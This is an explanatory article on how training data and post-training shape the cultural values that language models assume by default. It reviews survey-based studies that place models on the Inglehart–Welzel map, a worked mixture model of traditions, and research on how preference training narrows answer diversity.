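# Cross-cultural training data and cultural defaults in language models

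## What a cultural default is, and what could count as overcoming it

A language model's cultural default is the set of values, norms or places that its answer assumes when the prompt names no culture. A language model is a program trained on a very large collection of text to continue text, and companies turn such programs into assistants that people consult about work, illness, marriage and parents. The collection includes writing from many value traditions, which are shared norms and reasons about how to live, such as Confucian family ethics or liberal individualism. Yet when researchers ask the assistants about values, the answers are often closest to those of people in Western or English-speaking countries.

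Training on varied text could have two separate effects. It could keep a model from answering from the same framework every time, and it could let the model combine frameworks, so that reasons from two traditions bear on the same piece of advice. Suppose ageing parents ask their adult child to leave a good job abroad and come home. A model that gave individualist advice in some conversations and family-centred advice in others would have no single default, but it would not have combined the two traditions. A model with a strong default might still combine traditions well if a user asked it to.

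### How the concern arose

Psychologists had made a similar complaint about their own field. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues coined the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the people who take part in most behavioural science experiments. According to the cognitive science encyclopedia OECS, they meant it as a reminder not to generalise about humanity from a narrow sample. They also warned against treating everybody else as one "non-WEIRD" group, which is too broad a category to be informative.

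Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, extended the complaint to language models. They asked OpenAI's GPT the questions in the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs and values, and collected 1,000 answers to each. Then they measured how closely GPT's answers matched the average answers in each of 65 nations. Among the 49 nations for which they had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the match worsened as distance increased (r = −.70). Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with survey data from 107 countries and territories. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a standard map of national values.

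*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found the same pattern in a newer model, GPT-5. When given no cultural instruction, the model gave answers much closer to those of the United States than to those of Japan, Iran, India, France or China.

### Where culture enters training

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in passages of text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word more likely next time. Over trillions of words, it learns grammar, facts and many opinions, such as views on what children owe their parents, in whatever proportions the text contains them. Those proportions are uneven. Atari and colleagues point out that people outside WEIRD populations are less likely to use the internet, and that AI companies have a harder time collecting what they write. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural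 Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a model is far more likely to have encountered Christmas than Diwali in its training text.

Culture can enter at several points in post-training, which turns the predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with example answers, so a person or another model has to write the answer that a good assistant would give to the child abroad. In preference training, raters compare two answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer more often. A rater who finds "it is your life" more helpful than "go home" passes on a view of families, perhaps without noticing. Some companies also write down principles for their models, as Anthropic does in *Claude's constitution*. Pourdavood (2026) observes in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that specific groups of people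 write these texts, so the models may reflect those people's outlook. Many developers also train their models to reason, mostly on mathematics and code. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, tagged 5.6 million training and test examples for cultural content and found it in fewer than 1 per cent of the examples in a popular reasoning dataset.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these points produced a given lean. Tao and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 gave markedly more secular answers than GPT-3, and that OpenAI had introduced human feedback between the two. They name the raters' bias as a possible cause, but OpenAI had disclosed too little about its training for them to go further.

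### One dilemma, five answers

A user might ask an assistant, "My parents are in their seventies, my father has started to fall, and they want me to give up my job abroad and come home. What should I do?" The sample answers below are not model outputs. The first is an unmarked default.

> It is your life, and you are allowed to put your career first. Tell your parents kindly that you are staying, agree on a weekly call, and help them find local services.

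It treats the job as the child's to keep and the parents' request as pressure to manage. This is an individualist reading, but it isn't labeled as one, and a reader who shares it may see only common sense.

Real assistants lean this way. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, which is nearly the same as the dilemma above, an eldest child has an offer in another country, and the parents say they will be fine but are visibly struggling. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The average score was 4.23 in English with no country named, and 3.71 across nine countries when a sentence such as "I am from India" was added. The 4.23 average rests on only 30 answers, and the scoring models may share the same individualist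 lean.

The paper's main comparison, that the advice is more individualist than local opinion, has weaker support for this dilemma. Jeripity Venkata measures local opinion on it with item 31 of the World Values Survey, labeled "obedience". But in the item list in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), item 31 is about whether men make better business executives than women. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the advice leans individualist, but it means the size of the gap between the advice and what people in each country think about eldest children can't be relied on.

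A cultural cue is anything in a prompt that points to a culture, such as a country name, a language or a personal name. By this definition, every prompt contains a cue, because it has to be in some language. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) separates explicit cues, such as "I am from India", from implicit ones, which are culture-specific details in an otherwise neutral conversation, and counts how often each kind changes the model's answer. A low count may mean that the default already suits the culture. For two of the models, the American cue changed more answers than any other explicit cue, which fits poorly with the survey findings. However, the margins of error for single cultures are wide, and an answer can also change because the model overreacts to a country's name.

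Now let the user add that the family is Chinese. A model that answers from within one tradition when a cue calls for it is switching:

> Your parents raised you, and caring for them in person is your part of that bond. Give notice, go home this year, and look for work near them.

That may be what the user wanted, but it may also be a caricature. In the *Analects* (4.19), Confucius advises a child with living parents not to travel far, but allows travel if the child has a settled destination.

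Averaging looks for the midpoint:

> Ask your employer for a half-year arrangement, and spend six months of every year at home.

Averaging the answers of different traditions can produce one that no follower of any of them holds. Someone who thinks children owe their parents their presence may object to six months of absence, and someone who puts the career first may object to losing half of it. The answer gives neither of them a reason why six months is right. Averaging can be harder to notice in longer texts. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), models representing different cultural regions negotiated a common position on parents and children. They agreed that parents should have significant influence, "tempered by consideration of the child's personal aspirations and societal norms". Hardly anyone would object to that, but it would not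 help the child abroad decide.

A model can also lay the views side by side:

> A liberal individualist would say the choice is yours. A Confucian would say your parents have a claim on you. Only you can decide which matters more.

This is useful to a user who has heard only one of the two views, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. The last sentence also implicitly takes a side, because the two traditions disagree partly about whether the child alone should decide.

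Synthesis is harder to write, for people as well as for models:

> You owe your parents care whether or not it suits you. They need to be safe and not alone, which may or may not require you to live with them. Go home for a month, see your father's doctor, and work out with your parents what help they need. If only you can give it, move back. If others can, keep the work you have built your life around, pay your share, and give your parents fixed dates for your visits.

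A synthesis uses reasons from more than one tradition to resolve a conflict between them, in a way that adherents of each can recognise. In the sample, the duty is binding and the parents take part in the decision, as filial ethics would require. The child's own plans also count as a reason, as an individualist would insist. A fact about the father's needs settles the matter. A strict adherent could still object, such as one who holds that paid care is no care at all. The outcome may also look just like averaging, with the child abroad for most of the year and at home for some of it, so criteria for scoring synthesis need to cover the reasons and not only the recommended action.

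People do write answers of this kind. *APRiL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese social awareness, includes a human reply from a daughter whose mother wants her to marry a well-off man from their home town. The daughter says that raising her was not easy, that she does not want her parents to worry, and that the marriage and a career in a big city are hers to decide. The benchmark's assessment credits her for acknowledging her parents' sacrifices but marks her down for offering no concrete plan to continue the conversation. Plum and colleagues ask models for something similar, which they call "conflict reconciliation", where an answer specifies which norm takes precedence in which setting. This is less demanding than synthesis, because a rule of precedence can base the whole decision on one tradition.

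All of these answers except the first, the default, require coverage of traditions other than the one the default comes from. Coverage is how much a model knows about a tradition, whether or not it uses that knowledge without being asked. To switch, a model must know the tradition that the cue points to. To average or list positions, it must know the position each tradition takes, but not the reasons for it. To produce a synthesis, it must also know the reasons and have some sense of which demands an adherent would compromise on.

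But a model can have all of this knowledge and still give the first answer, because having knowledge of filial duty doesn't guarantee that the model will bring it up. In *The Culture Within* (2026), models picked the documented local behaviour from a set of options 82 to 94 per cent of the time, but often failed to produce it when they answered freely. We therefore can't answer either of the two questions from a good score on a quiz about Confucian ethics.

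### Country, language and tradition

Researchers can rarely observe a tradition directly, so they use countries or languages as stand-ins. These stand-ins are rough, as responses to item 38 of the World Values Survey show. The item asks whether people agree that "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents", which is close to the central question of the dilemma. In the World Values Survey (2023), 83 per cent of respondents in both the Kenyan and Philippine samples agreed, compared with 32 per cent in the Australian sample. (These figures and those below are unweighted, so they are not national estimates.) English is an official language in Kenya and the Philippines and the main language of Australia, so a prompt in English could come from any of the three. Tao and colleagues make the same point about Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. A country can also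 have several languages. Luxembourg, the example that Plum and colleagues work through, has three official ones.

People within the same country also disagree. Among Australians, 32 per cent agreed, 33 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, and 34 per cent disagreed. In Germany, 48 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. There is no single Australian answer for a model to match, and a model that aimed for the national average would answer "neither", the view of a third of the sample.

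Traditions also change as they cross borders. Confucian family ethics has a long history in both mainland China and Taiwan, but 98 per cent of the mainland sample agreed with the duty and 62 per cent agreed strongly, compared with 75 and 21 per cent of the Taiwanese sample. Matching figures do not point to a shared tradition either. Kenyans and Filipinos agree in equal numbers, but the survey item does not record their reasons, which a synthesis has to work with.

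### When a default is a fault

Without information about the user, a model's response still rests on some assumption. Even a clarifying question does, and "what do you want?" rests on a different assumption than "who else can look after them?" Plum and colleagues argue that bias is not automatically bad, because any view of the world that comes through language reflects a particular perspective. Defaults can also differ by topic. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that models produce with and without a named culture. For time, death and freedom, the answers without a named culture were closer to the American ones, but no single worldview prevailed across all the concepts tested.

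How well a cultural default serves users depends largely on who they are. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that when prompts did not specify a culture, 60 per cent of the responses of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, aligned most closely with the United States or the United Kingdom. That default is a fair guess for a service whose users live mostly in those two countries, but a poor one for a service in Nairobi or Manila. The poor guess does more harm when users take the answer for neutral advice, or when the answer stays the same after they have said where their family lives.

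Switching quickly to another culture's norms does not always solve the problem. Jeripity Venkata cautions that the audit measured how models behave, not what users in each country want. Some people who write from Delhi about their parents want to be told that they can stay abroad, and a model that lectured every user with an Indian name on filial duty would serve them worse than the default does.

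## Theory: why varied training text might or might not change the default

A model can predict the next word very well without favouring any tradition's view of family life, because it only has to learn which kind of answer goes with which context. A Singaporean advice column may reply to a worried son differently from a Californian one, and a good predictor learns both replies. If nothing in the prompt hints at where the text comes from, the best prediction weights each kind of reply by how common it is in the training text. On this argument, training on more traditions teaches the model more kinds of reply, but the overall mix still determines which kind it gives by default.

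Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a formal basis. They supposed that a hidden concept runs through each training document, so a model must infer the concept from the opening to predict the rest. They proved that such a model can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt by inferring the concept they share. The proof covers text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are statistical processes much simpler than real writing. But if a tradition is treated as the hidden concept, simple arithmetic shows how a model would answer with and without a cue.

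### A mixture of three traditions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that traditions A, B and C supply 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the training text about a child living abroad and their ageing parents, and that each gives a different answer. A model that samples answers in proportion to its training text will give A's answer to about 60 of every 100 people who ask. A model that always picks the most likely answer will give A's answer to all 100.

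An assistant can also fall between the two by sharpening the shares, which means raising each one to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. Cubing 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 gives 0.216, 0.016 and 0.003, or about 92, 7 and 1 per cent after rescaling. Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, also sharpens the shares. A temperature of one third, applied to whole answers, cubes their probabilities.

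If the developer collects more text from B and C until the shares are 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the same sharpening gives about 52, 35 and 13 per cent. Users see answers from B and C far more often than before, but A's answer is still the most likely, so a model that always picks the most likely answer still gives A's every time.

A cue has a much larger effect. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply each tradition's share by the probability of meeting the cue in that tradition's text. If the user mentions a festival that is 20 times likelier to come up in C's text than in A's or B's, C's weight rises from 15 to 300, while A stays at 60 and B at 25. C's share is then 300 out of 385, or about 78 per cent.

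| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, plain sampling | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Original text, likeliest answer only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Original text, sharpened | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Rebalanced text, plain sampling | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Rebalanced text, sharpened | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Original text, plain sampling, with a cue for C | 16% | 6% | 78% |

C's share of the text still matters for switching. If it were only 1 per cent, the same cue would raise the probability of C's answer to about 17 per cent. On this account, increasing the share from 1 to 15 per cent turns a model that rarely follows the cue into one that usually does, but A's answer remains the most likely without a cue until C's share grows much larger.

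The example does not allow for answers that combine traditions. Even a model that drew on every tradition equally often would therefore give each user one tradition's advice, chosen more or less at random.

### How contact between traditions could help

The example also keeps the traditions apart, as though the model stored three separate sets of answers. A real model processes every text with the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so learning C's text changes parameters that also produce A's answers. For example, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) found in *Double Trouble* that learning a second language changed how small models represented English concepts.

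Training on a narrow topic can change a model's answers on other topics. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then also stated that the United States has 38 states. The paper proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that each later training example shifts it towards the sort of character who would give that answer. Someone who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the United States had 38 states for a time. By the same reasoning, examples about duty to parents might change a model's advice on inheritance or medical consent. But individualist examples could spread just as far, and if most of the training text comes from one culture, that text may change the model's picture of a second culture more than text from the second changes its picture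 of the first.

A second argument for exposure is that it might teach a model a general skill in handling disagreement. People often write about their own tradition while arguing with someone from another, for example in letters between migrants and their parents or in court cases about who must support an elderly mother. To predict the next reply, a model has to learn what the other side would accept as an answer, and after enough such arguments it might learn something that applies to other disagreements. Some psychologists suspect that growing up in two cultures has a similar effect on people.

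The best evidence that variety can produce general skill comes from toy problems. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports an experiment with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models were given pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and had to predict the next output. When training included up to about 64 different rules, the models treated each new problem as if it followed one of the training rules, and they failed when it did not. Above a threshold of roughly 2,900 rules, they learned much as they would have with an unlimited supply, and they could solve problems with new rules.

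Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift in two other settings, including one where the model estimates an urn's contents from the balls drawn so far. They explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising the training tasks gives the most accurate predictions on those tasks, but the memorised solution gets more complex as the number of tasks grows, so with enough tasks the models learn a simpler general rule instead. With moderate task variety, the models used the general rule only temporarily and went back to memorising with longer training.

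It is unclear how far this carries over to values. All the regression rules came from one family, so there was a general method for the models to find. Nobody knows whether there is a general method for settling disputes between traditions. It is also unclear what counts as a task. If each tradition is one task, there may be few enough for a large model to memorise them all. But if each dispute between traditions is a task, the training text contains a vast number, and the toy results look more encouraging.

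### Telling the two cases apart

Suppose a developer trains two models on text that is 60 per cent from tradition A. The other 40 per cent comes from tradition B for the first model and from ten traditions, at 4 per cent each, for the second. With plain sampling, the mixture account predicts that both models give A's answer 60 per cent of the time. If the shares are cubed and rescaled, it predicts 77 per cent for the first model and 99.7 per cent for the second, so more variety would entrench the default because each of the ten small shares shrinks to almost nothing.

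Under the contact account, by contrast, the second model should bring in reasons from outside A more often, even without a cue. If it did so with A's share of the text and the post-training held fixed, the simple mixture account would be wrong. That account would also be wrong if a model trained on A and C only in separate texts could write a synthesis that adherents of each recognised.

To test the claim of a general skill, researchers could remove every training text in which two particular traditions meet, for example Confucian and Yoruba family ethics. They would then ask each model for advice on a conflict between the two, describing both positions in the prompt so that the model trained on more traditions couldn't do better simply by knowing more. If the model trained on ten traditions did no better than the model trained on A and one other, that would count heavily against the contact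 account. The researchers would also need to repeat the test at several points in training, given the reversal that Wurgaft and colleagues saw.

### Post-training can overwrite the mix

Both accounts start from the pretraining text, but users talk to a model that has also gone through post-training. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what standard preference training does when raters disagree about two answers. If a share *p* of the raters prefers answer *y*, the fully trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

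π_ref(*y*) × *p*^(1/β)

Here π_ref(*y*) is the answer's probability before preference training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' share to a power between 10 and 100. If β is 0.1 and two answers start out equally probable, an 80–20 split among raters becomes 99.9999 per cent against 0.0001 in the model's answers, and even a 55–45 split becomes about 88 against 12.

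This formula multiplies by the pretraining share only once but by the raters' share at least ten times, so a slim majority of raters can outweigh a large majority of the text. In the worked example, the text favours A over C by four to one. If 55 per cent of raters preferred C's answer to A's, the model would still end up giving C's about 65 per cent of the time. The formula describes the end point of training on pooled preferences, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

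Other work points to the same narrowing. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that, under common settings, the target of reinforcement learning is itself concentrated on a few outputs, so more thorough training would not restore variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the narrowing to raters, who systematically favour familiar text. If most raters come from one culture, the text they find familiar probably reflects that culture.

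Preference training may still leave a model's values mostly unchanged. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout post-training. Supervised fine-tuning set the stances quickly, and ordinary preference training rarely changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets expressed nearly the same values. In Slocum and colleagues' formula, that corresponds to a *p* of one half for each value, and raising both halves to the same power keeps them equal. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the paired answers differed in values, preference training could shift the stances.

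The fine-tuning data had a large effect. One small Llama model became far more neutral on immigration after fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. The same model moved towards supporting immigration when fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers, which means that the Llama model learned another assistant's default.

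*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the worked example. The researchers took survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and trained three models on them with five sequences of post-training methods. On reworded versions of the training questions, every sequence produced a model that leaned further than its training set towards whichever group had supplied more of the answers. This was still true when the researchers compared the probabilities of all the answers, so the extra lean did not come from always picking the likeliest one. On questions that the training had not covered, the models moved in the same direction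 but less far.

When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the shares in the training set, so sharpening is common but avoidable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also argues that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's outputs, and can correct too much variety as well as too little. Liu and colleagues' models, however, leaned too far after fine-tuning alone. The results may differ because the paper's finding applies to models close to the best achievable fit, while Liu and colleagues trained on rewordings of at most 200 questions per pair of groups.

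Their results also show that a balanced training set does not guarantee a balanced model. They gave Llama models different starting leans on the Democrat–Republican questions and then trained them again. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of answers removed the lean in every case. With direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, an even mix left most of the lean in place, and strongly leaning models needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Smaller models trained on a leaning model's answers to school mathematics problems also picked up some of its lean, even though those answers contained no opinions.

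*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much variety survives each stage of training in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a copy after every stage. It defines variety as how far apart in meaning 16 answers to the same prompt are. A version that learned to reason from the outputs of two other models lost 62 per cent of its variety in supervised fine-tuning. A version whose fine-tuning added data from a wider range of sources lost 38 per cent at that stage and another 23 points in preference training. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the reasoning version's loss reached 78 per cent. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent on average across all tasks. These figures do not show whose views were lost. The reasoning version's answers on PRISM still contradicted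 one another fairly often, which could mean either a real range of positions or inconsistency.

Post-training can also damage a model's ability to switch perspectives when instructed. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to take one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly every neutral question. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, including on questions about work and family, topics excluded from training.

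The worked example explains part of this. If training sharpens the shares before the user's cue arrives, C starts from 1.4 per cent, and the twentyfold cue raises it only to about 23 per cent. But Dierking and colleagues also found that the models often could no longer identify which of two answers expressed the requested view. In the example, this would correspond to a weaker cue.

Dierking and colleagues restored the lost ability by giving the most affected Llama models a little training in matching answers to views. Success at following either side rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, and the models mostly kept their trained default. Some of the gain may come from the similar wording of the two tasks, but such a fast recovery suggests that the models still had the knowledge. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports something similar for four character traits.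 The internal patterns for these traits appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining, and post-training changed how the model expressed them without erasing them. Traditions are more complicated than character traits, but if the same holds for them, pretraining leaves the model with lasting knowledge of the traditions it is exposed to, and later training determines how easily a user can reach that knowledge.

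### More languages without more traditions

A developer who wants variety may start by adding languages through translation, which is cheap. But an English advice column translated into Swahili keeps its assumptions about careers and parents, so it increases tradition A's share of the text even though it is counted as Swahili.

Translation can also weaken language as a cue. Suppose that all of C's text is in C's own language, along with a twentieth of A's and B's. A prompt in that language then raises the odds of C's answer twentyfold, and the model gives that answer 78 per cent of the time. If the developer translates a quarter of A's text into C's language and adds the translations to the collection, C's answer falls to 44 per cent and A's rises to 53. Training on more text in C's language has therefore switched the model's default in that language from C's answer to A's.

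Sahu and colleagues did not isolate translated text, but they found that the number of languages in a dataset is a poor guide to its cultural content. As they added languages one at a time, the number of places in the dataset kept growing, while the share of examples with cultural content soon levelled off. The collection method mattered more. Dolci, an instruction dataset partly written by machines, covers 114 languages, and 12 per cent of the prompts they tagged had cultural content. In Aya, which a multilingual community wrote by hand, the figure was 68 per cent across 109 languages.

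### What to balance

Even a developer with unlimited text from every tradition would have to decide how much of each to use. Weighting by the volume of existing text favours people who write a lot online. Weighting by population favours the traditions of large countries and nearly removes those of small ones. Luxembourg, for example, would get less than one word in ten thousand. Giving every tradition equal weight protects the small ones, but then somebody has to decide what counts as a tradition. The family ethics of mainland China and Taiwan, for example, could count as one tradition or two. These decisions change how much text each group gets. If traditions A, B and C each get a third, and A's adherents persuade the developer that religious and secular A are separate traditions, the two together get half.

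Sorting the text raises a similar problem. A memoir by a daughter who resented her filial duties discusses Confucian family ethics at length, but it may teach a model to advise against them. It would count as Confucian if texts were sorted by subject, but as individualist if they were sorted by the advice they support.

Developers could instead set the weights on the model's answers. Slocum and colleagues propose a form of preference training with a separate control for variety. At one setting, the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it, adjusted for the earlier model's leanings, although they got the best results somewhere between that setting and standard training. The developer must still choose the raters, which determines the weights. Dierking and colleagues let the developer state directly how often each perspective should appear. In theory, their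 method changes only those frequencies and not the choice of answers within each perspective. They leave open how to choose the target frequencies. They also apply the method across all the prompts on a topic, so the overall frequencies can match the target even if each person who asks about ageing parents still gets answers from only one tradition.

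## Surveys put to models: where their stated values fall among the world's countries

Anyone can ask a trained language model the questions that pollsters ask people, then look for the population whose answers are closest. Many researchers show the result on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which plots each country as a point. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built the map from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, personal freedom and a say in public decisions. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. Sweden is at the far right, Russia is well to the left, and the Confucian societies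 of East Asia are near the top.

### How a model gets a place on the map

The method comes from Tao and colleagues' study of five GPT models, which used the ten questions behind the map. Eight of these cover happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two are indices, one based on the goals respondents choose for their country, such as keeping order or protecting free speech, and the other on the qualities they want children to learn, such as independence or obedience.

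They started from 393,536 sets of human answers from surveys between 2005 and 2022. They standardised each question, subtracting the average answer and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point question and a four-point question count equally. Principal component analysis then found two weighted sums of the ten answers that capture as much as possible of the variation between people. After a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, these sums became the axes, and a fixed formula stretched them to the scale of the published map:

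x = 1.81 × (first component) + 0.38

y = 1.61 × (second component) − 0.01

Averaging the scores of a country's respondents gives the country's point. Five countries lacked valid answers to at least one question, which left 107.

The model goes through the same steps as a human respondent. Tao and colleagues told it that it was "an average human being" and asked for a number without reasons. They set the temperature to zero so that the model gave its most likely answer, and for all but the oldest model they repeated the questionnaire with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". They standardised the answers with the human averages and standard deviations, applied the human weights, and averaged the resulting points. They then measured cultural distance as the straight-line distance from the model's point to a country's point. *Accurate in space,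 unreliable in time* (2026) uses simpler weights, counting every component of an axis equally for both people and models, so that any gap between them comes from the answers and not from the scoring.

GPT-4o, the newest of the five models, was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan, 4.00 from Libya and 3.95 from Ghana. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They agreed less on the axis from traditional to secular values, where GPT-4 was close to the global average and GPT-4o was more secular.

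A model's position on the map leaves out much of the detail in its answers. Inglehart and Welzel report that the two axes account for more than 70 per cent of the variation between countries, but Tao and colleagues found that they account for only 39 per cent of the variation between individuals, and a model is scored as an individual. A model that gave devout answers on religion and approving ones on abortion could land near one whose answers were mildly religious and mildly disapproving. For the same reason, the map cannot show whether a model combines traditions. A point midway between Sweden and Jordan could come from Swedish answers to some questions and Jordanian answers to others, or from middling answers to all of them.

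GPT-4o landed beside Finland even though it was instructed to answer as an average human being. The survey's average respondent scores zero on both components, which the formula converts to a point at about (0.38, −0.01). A model that took the instruction literally and predicted the average respondent's answers well would land there. Either GPT-4o was giving something like its own view, or it has a mistaken picture of the average human. The study can't tell which, and the two explanations would have different implications for a user who asks for advice.

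Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as a person born and living in a named country. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The model had evidently learned enough about Jordan to do well on these ten questions but did not use that knowledge unless asked, as the mixture account in the previous section would predict. For Finland, however, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers are close to Finland's, but the answers it gives as a Finn are not, so the nearest country is a poor guide to what the model learned from. Across all countries, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71 per cent.

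Even the direction of the lean is open to interpretation. The association that runs the World Values Survey observes that populations drift towards the upper right of the map as they become more prosperous and educated, and calls this an "emancipatory moral progression". Depending on whether they accept that description, readers could see a model at the far right as ahead of most of humanity or as Western.

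### Matching whole distributions of answers

A single number per question also hides how much people disagree and how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared full distributions of answers instead. They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they recorded the probability that a model gave to each option and the share of respondents in each country who chose it. They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge, and averaged the scores over all questions.

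The one Anthropic model tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Its answers were also much more concentrated on a single option than those of any of these populations. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the strong economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, whereas 41 per cent of people in the United States and 83 per cent in Russia chose it.

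Naming a country changed the answers here too, sometimes too much. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model switched to a stereotype and gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent. About 31 per cent of Russians chose that option, roughly the same share as Americans.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied the approach to models including GPT-5. They had each model write out the percentage of answers that each option should receive, using 144 questions and 66 countries. GPT-5's distributions matched the survey answers best on average, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, a model that writes out percentages may be recalling opinion polls, in which case the score partly measures how well its training data covers those polls.

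Liu, Kaneko and Chu's most useful addition is a baseline that measures how well the average of all countries' answers matches each country. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose best match was the United States, also scored high with Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the human average matched those three even better. A country can therefore appear close to a model simply because its people give typical answers. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the human average did, some other developed countries better, and most countries worse.

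### Claude and the 90 countries

Pourdavood's March 2026 study is the most detailed of a single model. It uses 55 World Values Survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, chosen because countries disagree strongly about them. The questions cover moral permissibility, gender and family, religion, tolerance, political authority and the economy. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked each question five times and told to select the option that best represented its view. It gave a usable answer 233 times out of 275 and refused 41 times. It answered 52 of the questions at least once, which allowed a comparison with national averages.

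Claude's answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (*r* = 0.861), followed by those of the Netherlands (0.846) and New Zealand (0.844). Pakistan (0.289) and Libya (0.284) came last. The United States ranked 14th, at 0.769, so "American" may be the wrong name for this default. The exact rank is less certain than the general region, because the 95 per cent interval for the United States runs from 0.627 to 0.861, which reaches Germany's figure, and Pourdavood reports no test of the difference between the two countries. Comparing whole distributions produced nearly the same ranking.

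The paper claims that Claude's positions lie beyond those of every surveyed nation. On 31 of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer, Claude's whole confidence interval fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude always answered 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Claude also scored slightly above every country on a self-expression score that Pourdavood computed from the relevant questions, with 1.881 against 1.869 for Denmark, the highest-scoring country.

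But the comparison sets one respondent against national averages, which rarely reach the end of a scale. If 80 per cent of a country's people answered 10 and the rest answered 5, the average would be 9, and four fifths of the population would fall beyond their own country's average. The problem is clearest with yes-or-no questions. Answers to whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours are coded 1 or 2, and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so every individual answer falls outside that range. Claude may be unusual in giving the liberal answer to so many questions at once, but Pourdavood would have to compare it with individual people to find out how unusual it is.

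On 40 of the 47 questions, Claude gave the same answer every time, so the confidence interval has zero width. But the interval reflects only repeats of a single wording, and would not show whether another wording would have changed the answer.

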